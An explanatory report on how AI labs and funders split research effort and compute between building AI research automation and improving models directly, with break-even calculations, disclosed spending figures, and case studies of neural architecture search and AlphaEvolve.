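# How AI labs and funders divide research effort between automating AI development and improving AI models directly

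## The two kinds of work and where research budgets go

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models, which learn from enormous amounts of data to write text, produce software and do many other tasks. Each new model requires skilled people, money and specialised chips. Labs can use these resources to improve the next model directly, for instance by testing better training methods. They can also put some of them into AI systems that do AI research, in the hope that later models will arrive sooner. Investors, charities and governments face a similar choice when they decide which labs and projects to fund.

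Until about 2025, automating AI development was mostly theoretical. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026. People who study the field disagree about what such figures mean. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some observers who expect fully automated research and a rapid jump in AI capabilities, and others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools. In either case, a lab has to divide its budget between the two kinds of work.

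### Definitions

Direct capability work is research whose immediate product is a more capable or cheaper model. Examples include finding a better mix of training data and halving the cost of answering a user's question. Research automation means building or running AI systems that carry out tasks in AI research and development (R&D). Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps with little human input.

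Building automation and running it are separate expenses. A lab builds automation when it makes better research tools, such as a model trained to debug experiments or software that lets forty agents share a cluster of chips without disrupting one another's work. It runs automation when it pays to use its existing tools for research. Building is an investment that costs money now and may pay back over many later projects, while running is a recurring expense, more like a salary.

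Running automation can overlap with direct capability work. An agent that tunes the training recipe for the next model does what a person would otherwise have done, and the result is a better model either way. So a lab must decide how much to spend on research tools versus models, and then how much of its research to give to agents versus people.

### Six phases of AI research

To see where each kind of work turns up, it helps to have a list of what AI researchers do all day. Economists who track automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be much use here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research institute that studies trends in AI, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. A lab can do either kind of work in every phase. The cases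 in this table are illustrative:

| Phase | Direct capability work | Research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Research leads choose which of two training recipes to scale up for the next model | A team develops an agent that ranks proposed experiments by likely gain per hour of chip time (building) |
| Design | A researcher sketches a change to the model's internal structure | An agent turns a one-line idea into a full experimental plan (running) |
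| Build | Engineers write training code and assemble a dataset | A coding agent writes the code for a test (running) |
| Run | Staff watch a training run and restart it when a chip fails | Engineers give an agent the access and alarms it needs to watch runs overnight (building) |
| Analyse | A researcher works out why the new model does badly on long documents | An agent reads the logs of 500 finished experiments and flags odd results (running) |
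| Communicate | A researcher writes the memo that persuades colleagues to adopt a new method | An agent answers colleagues' questions about a failed job (running) |

Epoch AI's researchers also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they think current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The researchers call the ratings subjective. They also concede that a list based on how humans work, which includes tasks such as writing memos that agents might never need to send each other, may leave out the work that matters most if AI systems make progress in some other way.

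OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify the output of its own coding agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. Every category had grown by August, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. This suggests a lot of automation in the Build and Run phases and very little in Decide. The measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, and a decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than a thousand lines of code.

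### Hard cases

Some projects do not fit into a single category. Anthropic sells its coding agent, Claude Code, to customers, and its own engineers also use it. Adding features that customers want is product development, which Anthropic would presumably pay for even if its researchers never used the program. Connecting the agent to the company's training cluster is work on automation. A reasonable test is to count work as automation if the lab would stop paying for it when its own researchers could not use the result.

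A lab can also use automation that someone else built. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reported that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, while a dedicated DeepMind team works to close the gap with Anthropic in coding tools. That team is building Google's own automation, and probably a future product as well.

A general model that is also good at research is harder to classify. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 for uses ranging from spreadsheets to biology, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also describes it as the company's strongest model yet for accelerating AI research. By the definition above, training such a model is direct capability work because the immediate product is a more capable model, and the help it gives researchers is a by-product. But if the lab adds training that it would not have done for customers alone, the cost of that extra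 training belongs under building automation.

AI-written chip code shows how one project can combine direct capability work with both building and using automation. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. Together with the model's broader kernel work, this cut serving costs by 20%. The model also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own "draft model", a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them. The resulting changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient. This is direct capability work because the goal is a cheaper model, but OpenAI was also using automation, since agents did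 much of the labour. It had built some of that automation earlier by training GPT-5.6 specifically to write kernels and investing in software that checks whether the kernels are correct.

Synthetic data, or training material generated by a model, has the longest history of these cases. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* gives examples from 2022 of AI contributing directly to AI research, one in which a model supplied training data and another in which AI helped supervise training. If a model generates a million worked arithmetic problems using a method that a person specified, the model is best counted as part of the training process, and the project as direct capability work. If an agent chooses which data to make, tests the mixture and discards the bad batches, it is doing a researcher's task, and the project counts as automation. Many projects probably fall between the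 two, so any figure for a lab's spending on automation will depend on how its accountants classify them.

### Whether labs really have a choice

The hard cases invite the objection that the two kinds of work are not really separate. Research agents are mostly general models with some software around them, so a lab that wants better agents needs a better model, and training one improves the agents with little extra work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on a set of tests that OpenAI built from real AI research tasks, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI was going to sell the new model anyway. On this view, the best way to automate research is to improve models directly, and the split only reflects how the work is classified.

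Better general models probably are the main source of better research automation, but other scores in the same launch post suggest that models with similar general ability can differ widely at the research tasks that matter for automation. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad outside measure, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.8. On OpenAI's research tests, Terra scored 56.3%, almost 15 points above GPT-5.5. This is one pair of models on OpenAI's own tests, and the company did not explain the gap. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that research skill simply rises with general ability.

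Choosing training targets is thus still a separate decision. A lab chooses whether to put training effort into writing kernels and debugging experiments or into, say, answering medical questions. The kernel training described above was one such choice.

Building internal tools also takes research effort. A strong model does little for research until somebody connects it to the lab's code, gives it permissions and checks its output. Anthropic built an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code, and OpenAI had to write its research tests. While engineers build such tools, they are not improving the next model.

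A chip that is running a research agent cannot train a model at the same time, so labs have to divide their chips between the two. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next generations of Gemini, the company's main model. Labs can also reassign chips quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, though these chips moved between models, not between the two kinds of work.

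Staffing decisions are the easiest for outsiders to observe. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a company she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on AI that improves itself. Investors make the same kind of choice when they decide which companies to fund. The article also described Discovery Loop, a start-up with money from venture capital firms and computing power from Google, which plans to apply its automated research system to its own AI designs first.

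### What labs spend, and what they disclose

Large labs spend most of their research money on compute, or chip time, which they use in three ways. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a finished model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas before that run, usually on smaller models. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, whether it is answering a customer or working as a research agent. Building automation can use all three kinds. Running it always uses inference compute and usually experiment compute too, because research agents typically need to run experiments.

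Much of this spending goes toward improving algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. As a rough example, they say the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

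Economists compare the value of more chips with the value of more researchers using elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that research output $Y$ depends on experiment compute $X$ as $Y = X^{0.4}$. The elasticity is the exponent, 0.4, so 10% more experiment compute yields about 4% more research, and twice as much yields about 32% more. Because elasticities have no units, they can be compared directly between chips and people, and under some conditions they also indicate what share of a budget each should get.

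The best public evidence on how labs use research compute comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026, and set them beside an earlier estimate for OpenAI. For the Chinese companies the total for research compute came from the share documents. The cost of the final training runs they had to work out, by the formula

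$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chip's peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

where speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed which the chip achieves in practice. A run of $10^{24}$ operations, on chips with a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second at 25% utilisation, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that comes to roughly $2.2 million.

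| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide error bars. Around 40% of the MiniMax training estimate comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although Denain and Wu consider that figure too low because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. The shares are also based on spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation performed. Even so, only a very large error would overturn the finding that all three companies spent most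 of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

The remaining 77% to 90% paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. People probably directed nearly all of this work, so the remainder was not a budget for research automation. A later disclosure by OpenAI supports this. In July 2026, OpenAI said that internal coding inference (in effect, the chip time of its coding agents) had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of research compute. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of 2026, and it was presumably smaller still in 2024.

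The 100-fold figure doesn't show where the share started, beyond that ceiling, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI also said that its internal use of agent tokens rose about 22-fold over the same months. It did not explain why the two figures differ. They may cover different groups of staff, or the difference may reflect a move to larger models. OpenAI cautioned that neither figure measures research progress.

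By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year respectively, so for the heaviest users, the agents may well cost as much as employing the person. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, and the company did not publish a total.

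No lab publishes its split between research automation and direct capability work. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports, that Anthropic's 2025 expenses were $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for serving customers and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The estimate doesn't list automation separately because the press reports don't. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference compute as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and ask labs to publish it.

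Labs have a commercial reason to withhold this kind of information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Google also has not disclosed what proportion of Gemini's development compute its agents control.

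### What the labs say they are aiming for

The labs are more open about their intentions, which they often describe using the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), though they define it differently. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Others use it for any use of AI to help make better AI, and by that standard every large lab is already doing it.

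OpenAI has the most specific targets. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026 it said it had reached that goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision than the intern, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI would be moving from Build and Run into Decide.

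OpenAI qualifies these goals by saying that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. It tracks AI self-improvement as a separate risk category, and in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies a release, it reported that no model in the family reached the "High" threshold in that category. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards, but also argues that the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

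Anthropic has announced no comparable date. It says that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, that full self-improvement is not inevitable, and that the world would be better off with the option to slow or pause. It expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause.

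Google DeepMind's public statements about automated AI research are hard to reconcile. Section headings in Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), state that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. In late November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The conflict may be partly a matter of wording, since the article uses the term for AI that assists scientists, and Kavukcuoglu has also said that a complete loop without people is still far off. TNW reported that another DeepMind executive had presented the industry's capital spending as a bet on self-improvement, and TNW objected that this capability does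 not yet exist. Google has not said how much of Gemini's recent improvement came from automated research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disagreement is substantive.

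## When building a research tool pays for itself

A lab that builds research tools gives up some progress now in return for faster research later. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how much the tools speed up research and how long the lab can use them.

### The break-even point

Suppose a lab with 100 researchers wants to make as much progress as possible in the next 24 months. If nobody builds tools, it has 2,400 researcher-months for direct capability work. If 20 of the researchers build tools for the first six months, that takes 120 researcher-months away from direct work. All 100 then work on models for the remaining 18 months, a total of 1,800 researcher-months. To make up for the lost work, the tools must raise everyone's output during those 18 months by 120/1,800, or 6.7%. If they raise it by 10%, the lab has a net gain equivalent to 60 researcher-months of work.

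More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the staff builds tools for $d$ months and the horizon is $T$ months, the break-even gain is

$$g = \frac{f\,d}{T-d}$$

With 20% of the staff building, this gives:

| Time spent building | 12-month horizon | 24-month horizon | 36-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.7% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 6 months | 20% | 6.7% | 4% |
| 12 months | Never pays | 20% | 10% |

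Delays in building the tools raise the required productivity gain because they use more staff time and leave less time to recover it. If the six-month project takes a year, the required gain triples to 20%. If the tools are ready on time but researchers take another six months to start using them, the required gain is 10%. If five people have to maintain the tools for the remaining 18 months, the other 95 must become 12.3% more productive.

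A 6.7% gain in the lab's total research output is harder to reach than it may sound, because most tools help with only part of the work. If researchers spend a quarter of their time writing code, a coding tool has to cut that time by a quarter to raise total output by 6.7%. The gain must also be net of running costs, which can be as large as a salary for the heaviest users of agents.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how a research team should divide a fixed budget between machines and people. In this model, a machine is worth using for a task only if it produces more per dollar than a person does, however capable it is. Jones also finds that a small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of spending, so better agents help more at labs that already spend heavily on them. If agents account for 10% of a lab's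 research budget, making them 10% more productive speeds up research by about 1%. If they account for half the budget, the same improvement speeds it up by about 5%.

### How long to keep building

A lab can use the break-even formula to judge a single project, but not to decide how much of its total effort to put into tools or when to stop. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any lab.

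Let $m$ be research productivity, which starts at 1, and let $s$ be the share of effort that goes into tools. Tools make productivity grow at the rate $ks$, and the rest of the lab's effort produces progress, $P$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,s\,m, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = (1-s)\,m$$

The lab chooses $s$ at each moment to maximize total progress by the horizon $T$. The constant $k$ measures how good the lab is at building tools. If $k = 0.5$ per year and the whole lab built tools for a year, productivity would rise by about 65%.

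One extra unit of effort at time $t$ produces $m$ units of progress if the lab spends it on direct work. If the lab spends it on tools, it raises productivity by $km$ for the remaining $T-t$ years, which yields $km(T-t)$ units if the lab does only direct work from then on. Tools are therefore the better use when $k(T-t) > 1$, that is, when more than $1/k$ years remain. The case for tools is even stronger further from the horizon, because better tools also help the lab build the next ones. Since neither activity has diminishing returns in this model, the lab should put all its effort into tools until $1/k$ years before the horizon and all of it into direct work after that.

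With $k = 0.5$ a year, $1/k$ is two years, so a lab with a horizon under two years builds no tools. A lab with a four-year horizon builds tools for two years and then makes 5.4 units of progress in the other two, compared with 4 units if it had built none. With a three-year horizon, the advantage is smaller, at 3.3 units compared with 3.

This rule agrees with the break-even case above. Twenty people working for six months use a tenth of the lab's yearly effort. A 6.7% gain from that effort means $k$ is about 0.67, so $1/k$ is 18 months, the time the lab had left to use the tools.

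Economists have studied the same trade-off for decades. In the Uzawa-Lucas growth model, people divide their time between producing goods and learning skills that will make them more productive, and skills grow by the same equation as $m$ does here. In the Feldman-Mahalanobis model, which influenced Indian planning in the 1950s, a country can invest in factories that make consumer goods or factories that make machines, and a planner with a long horizon builds the machine factories first.

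No real lab would stop improving its models for two years, and the model leaves out several reasons why. One is diminishing returns. The first few tool builders can fix the worst delays, while the eightieth may be polishing something that already works. Suppose that productivity grows in proportion to $\sqrt{s}$ instead of $s$, so that four times as many builders only double the rate of improvement. The best share for tools is then

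$$s = \tan^2\!\left(\frac{k\,(T-t)}{2}\right)$$

until this reaches 100%, which happens when $\pi/(2k)$ years remain. With $k = 0.5$, the lab should put 87% of its effort into tools three years before the horizon, 30% two years before and 6.5% one year before. So diminishing returns do not simply argue for fewer tools. The lab with a two-year horizon, which built none in the simpler model, now starts with 30% of its effort on them.

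Discounting, or valuing early progress more than late progress, makes tools less attractive. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the lab in the simple model switches to direct work about 2.6 years before the horizon instead of two. If the discount rate is as high as $k$, the lab never builds tools. Discounting only changes the date of the switch in the simple model, but with diminishing returns it lowers the share of effort spent on tools throughout. A risk that the lab will run out of money before it benefits from its tools has much the same effect.

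Labs also need revenue. If a lab has to keep 60% of its researchers on models that customers will buy, the best plan under the simple model is to put the other 40% on tools until $1/k$ years before the horizon, and none after that. A lab that faces all three pressures would normally divide its effort, with the share for tools falling as its deadline gets closer.

Little research has been published on what $k$ might be. Cunningham and colleagues list the decision to automate AI research as a topic for future work, and suggest studying which tasks labs choose to automate as their models improve. Tadepalli's later model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assumes that a lab assigns its people and chips to maximise current research output. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research. Jones takes the available tools as given. A lab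 that wanted to use a model like the one above would have to estimate $k$ from its own past projects.

### When tools go out of date

Both calculations assume that a tool keeps its value until the horizon. AI tools may not last that long, because the next general model can often do the same job without them. If a tool is useful for only $L$ months, the break-even gain becomes $fd/L$. For the 20 people who built for six months, the break-even gain is 10% if the tool is useful for a year and 40% if it is useful for three months.

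Scientists who built their own computers faced this problem long ago. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which uses computers to study the interiors of stars, describes a specialised parallel machine that its author helped build. It reports that soon after the team finished the machine, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched the original for less money. The original still did the research it was built for, but a lab that expected to use such a machine for many years would have overestimated its return.

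Research agents may become outdated even faster, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on OpenAI's research tests. Software a team wrote to work around GPT-5.5's mistakes could easily have become unnecessary, while software that gave agents access to the company's cluster would probably still have been useful.

### Starting now or waiting

If tools keep getting easier to build, it may be better to wait. The classic version of this idea is a half-joking paper by astronomers, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take $N$ months on today's computer then finishes after

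$$t_{\text{finish}} = w + N \cdot 2^{-w/18}$$

months if the scientist waits $w$ months and buys a faster machine. The best waiting time is

$$w^* = t_c \ln\frac{N}{t_c}, \qquad t_c = \frac{18}{\ln 2} \approx 26 \text{ months}$$

Any job that takes less than 26 months should start immediately. For a job of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and run it for 26 months, which finishes the job 3.25 months sooner than starting now.

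If coding agents doubled the speed of tool-building every year, the equivalent threshold would be about 17 months, so a six-month project should start at once. But following this rule only gives the earliest finishing date. A lab also cares about cost, and its researchers can do direct work while they wait.

Suppose the lab with 100 researchers and a 24-month horizon delays its tool project by six months. With tool-building speed doubling every year, the same 20 people would then need only 4.2 months, which saves about 35 researcher-months. But the lab would get to use the tools for about 13.8 months instead of 18. Starting now is better if the tools would raise output by more than about 8.3%, and waiting is better if they would raise it by between about 6.2% and 8.3%. Below about 6.2%, the lab should not build the tools at all. So a very useful tool is worth building straight away, even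 if it would take less work next year.

This reasoning depends on a forecast of how fast tools will improve. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation for scientists planning large simulations, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. The record of how quickly tools can be built with AI is much shorter than the record for computer chips was in 1999, so a lab should be less confident about a plan that relies on forecasting that speed.

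### The argument for automating first

Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that automating AI research should come before almost everything else. In Paleka's view, a lab has little reason yet to automate other kinds of work, except to raise capital or earn money, and can leave unrelated abilities until further work on automating research no longer speeds it up by much.

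The argument depends on labs being able to use their improvements to make further improvements. Paleka contrasts labs with individual researchers, whose extra productivity goes mostly into models and rarely makes them faster later. A lab knows where its delays are, and it can record what its researchers do, train models to do the same, and move people and chips to whatever is slowest. One objection is that many of these improvements can yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed. A lab would need a steady supply of new things to automate, and even then the gains might not compound.

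Paleka also believes that large gains are possible without new scientific ideas. Useful tasks to automate include turning instructions into code, running experiments, looking for bugs and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and labs can train models on them by generating examples or having models imitate what their own staff type. Judging which research ideas are good is much harder to train for, because the evidence arrives long afterwards. The growth of coding agents since Paleka wrote this supports the claim. But the next general model is most likely to handle the tasks that are easy to train for, so specialised tools for those tasks are most at risk of becoming obsolete.

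Other work also has to be worth postponing. Eric Drexler's *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that automation will make difficult projects easier, while differences in their value will remain. If a new capability would take two years to develop today but only two months after more research is automated, a lab loses little by waiting. But labs need customers and investors in the meantime. Running a large lab costs billions of dollars a year, so Paleka's exception for earning money and raising capital could cover a large part of what a lab does. And if automation makes every project easier, it also makes research tools easier to build, which is a reason to postpone some of them too.

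Automating first is urgent only if late starters are at a disadvantage. Drexler compares new capabilities to gates that open only for people already pushing on them, since teams learn what works by trying. This is a fair objection to the waiting calculation, which assigns no value to experience. But experience can spread through published methods and commercial products, and a company that buys a finished tool can skip most of the failures its developers went through.

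Drexler's priorities only partly match Paleka's. Drexler's essay is mainly about which capabilities society should want first, and it favours scientific and medical tools over systems that could weaken biosecurity. Drexler also mentions that people in research organisations advance their careers more by making visible progress on established measures than by building infrastructure for an uncertain future. If so, labs may build too few tools even when the tools would be worth the effort.

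The argument for automating first is strongest for a lab with several years of secure funding and good ideas for tools that it could not buy later. It is much weaker for a lab that has to impress investors within a year.

### Neural architecture search

Researchers have tried to automate a central part of AI research before. In neural architecture search, a program proposes structures for a neural network, tests them and typically uses the results to choose what to try next. Researchers had done this work by hand, so the method is a useful early test of whether research tools are worth building.

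The first automated searches for neural network designs took a lot of computing time. According to *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024), a well-known search published in 2017 used 800 GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, for 28 days, or nearly 540,000 GPU-hours. A later method, which let candidate networks share what they had learned, needed only 8 to 10 GPU-hours. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) describes a search that took less than four hours on one GPU.

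The expensive searches found modestly better networks. In the 2019 paper's comparison on a standard image-recognition test, MobileNet-V2, which people designed, had an error rate of 28.0%. AmoebaNet-A, which was found by a search that ran on 450 GPUs for seven days, had an error rate of 25.5% but needed almost twice as much arithmetic per image.

It was also unclear how much of the improvement came from the search methods. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared leading methods with random search, which picks designs without learning from earlier results, and found random search competitive. None of the published methods it surveyed was exactly reproducible. Most of the papers reported only the best network found, presumably from a single run.

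If random choices do nearly as well as a sophisticated search, much of the credit belongs to the people who decided which designs the program could consider. Their choices also limited what it could discover. Human researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture used in most current language models, in 2017, during the same period as the expensive searches.

General-purpose models now do part of this work. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plan and write candidate networks. Its main runs on 17 tasks cost $988, or less than $60 each, and only $220 of that went to the language model. These figures exclude repeated runs and side experiments. A lab that invested heavily in architecture search in 2017 paid for a tool that became thousands of times cheaper to run within about two years. Its researchers gained experience, but once they published their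 methods, competitors could benefit without paying for the early experiments.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a more encouraging case. A language model proposes changes to a program, and automated tests score the results. AlphaEvolve stores the programs in a database and includes some of the better ones in later prompts, so the model can build on them.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by an average of 23%. The kernel accounts for only part of the work, so Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Tuning the kernel took days instead of several months of engineering. An early version of AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Some machines run out of memory while their processors still have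 spare capacity. The new rule reduces this waste, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

These percentages are small, but they apply to an enormous amount of computing. For every $10 billion a company spends on computing each year, a 0.7% saving is worth $70 million. Google has not published what AlphaEvolve cost to develop. The announcement names 18 developers, and if each had worked on it full-time for two years at $1 million per person per year, staff would have cost $36 million. This estimate leaves out chips and the many other people who helped, but it suggests that the job-scheduling rule alone could have paid for the project. A small lab with the same tool would have saved far less. The rule also benefits all of Google's computing,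 so only part of the saving went to AI research.

Other results were worth less than they first appeared. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, but software used later in the design process independently caught the same problem, so the change saved little or nothing. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and underlying models as moderate, and say such improvements take months to reach its next version.

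A tool like this also has to be set up for each use. It needs an automatic test that can score every attempt, and writing a good one can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind reported in its announcement that most of its mathematical problems took only hours to set up. Research on AI models can be messier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. They typically designed a test environment, did a small run, worked out why the results were worse on new data, did a larger run, and then fixed new computing problems.

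A tool that takes a long time to build has to be useful many times to save time overall. If it takes 120 researcher-months to build, and each use saves three months of engineering but needs half a month of preparation, it makes up for the build time after 48 uses. AlphaEvolve seems to have had enough uses to do this. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, Google DeepMind says it now uses the agent regularly in chip design. In one project, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a task that had previously taken people months.

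Labs that did not build such a tool can now buy one. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release of AlphaEvolve to Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and the tool became generally available in July 2026. A competitor that waited missed the early savings but avoided the development cost. Google can now earn revenue from a tool it first built for its own use.

Much simpler software may get similar results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two basic methods. One asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully and asked for new ones. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. The method that reused earlier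 programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of them, and independent sampling did so on four.

This evidence against elaborate systems is not conclusive. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and AlphaEvolve did much better than any of the three methods on one problem, probably with a larger budget. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve, its performance on two test problems fell. More complicated software may be worth having for long searches on hard problems, even if it adds little to short ones.

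The clearest result in the comparison was that redefining a problem improved the outcome far more than searching alone. On one task, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested reached the same value. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider range of solutions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. Better models may soon replace a lab's search software, but they will still need well-chosen problems and reliable tests. A lab that expects its tools to age quickly should probably put more of its tool-building effort into those problems and tests.

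## What measured speed-ups show so far

To use the break-even formula, a lab needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. The many figures that labs and outside researchers published in 2026 range from no significant speed-up to a factor of 52. Much of the spread comes from differences in what was measured.

### Four meanings of "speed-up"

| Meaning | What someone might count | Why the next one may not follow |
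|---|---|---|
| More activity | Agent hours, lines of code, experiments | Agents can repeat work or do work that nobody needed |
| Faster tasks | Hours to fix a bug or set up an experiment | The researcher may spend the saved time waiting for chips or for a colleague's review |
| More research output | Useful results per researcher per month | The additional results may add less to the model |
| Faster progress in models | Yearly rise in a capability score | |

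Suppose a researcher's usual project takes ten days: four to write the code, four waiting for experiments and two to study the results. An agent now writes the code in one day. Because the agent's work is cheap, the researcher asks for three versions and throws two away. Coding is four times faster, and the amount of code written per day has risen more than fourfold. But the project still takes seven days, so research output has risen by only 43%. If the extra projects test weaker ideas, so that the average project improves the model 30% less than before, the model improves no faster than it did without the agent.

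Models can also improve faster for reasons that have nothing to do with automation, such as a large purchase of chips.

### More activity

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, added up over agents that may run simultaneously, including those started by other agents. It measures running time, so it would fall if a new model did the same work twice as fast. The median researcher's bill of more than $600 a day is no better as a measure of research, since an agent that makes no progress costs as much per token as one that finds the bug.

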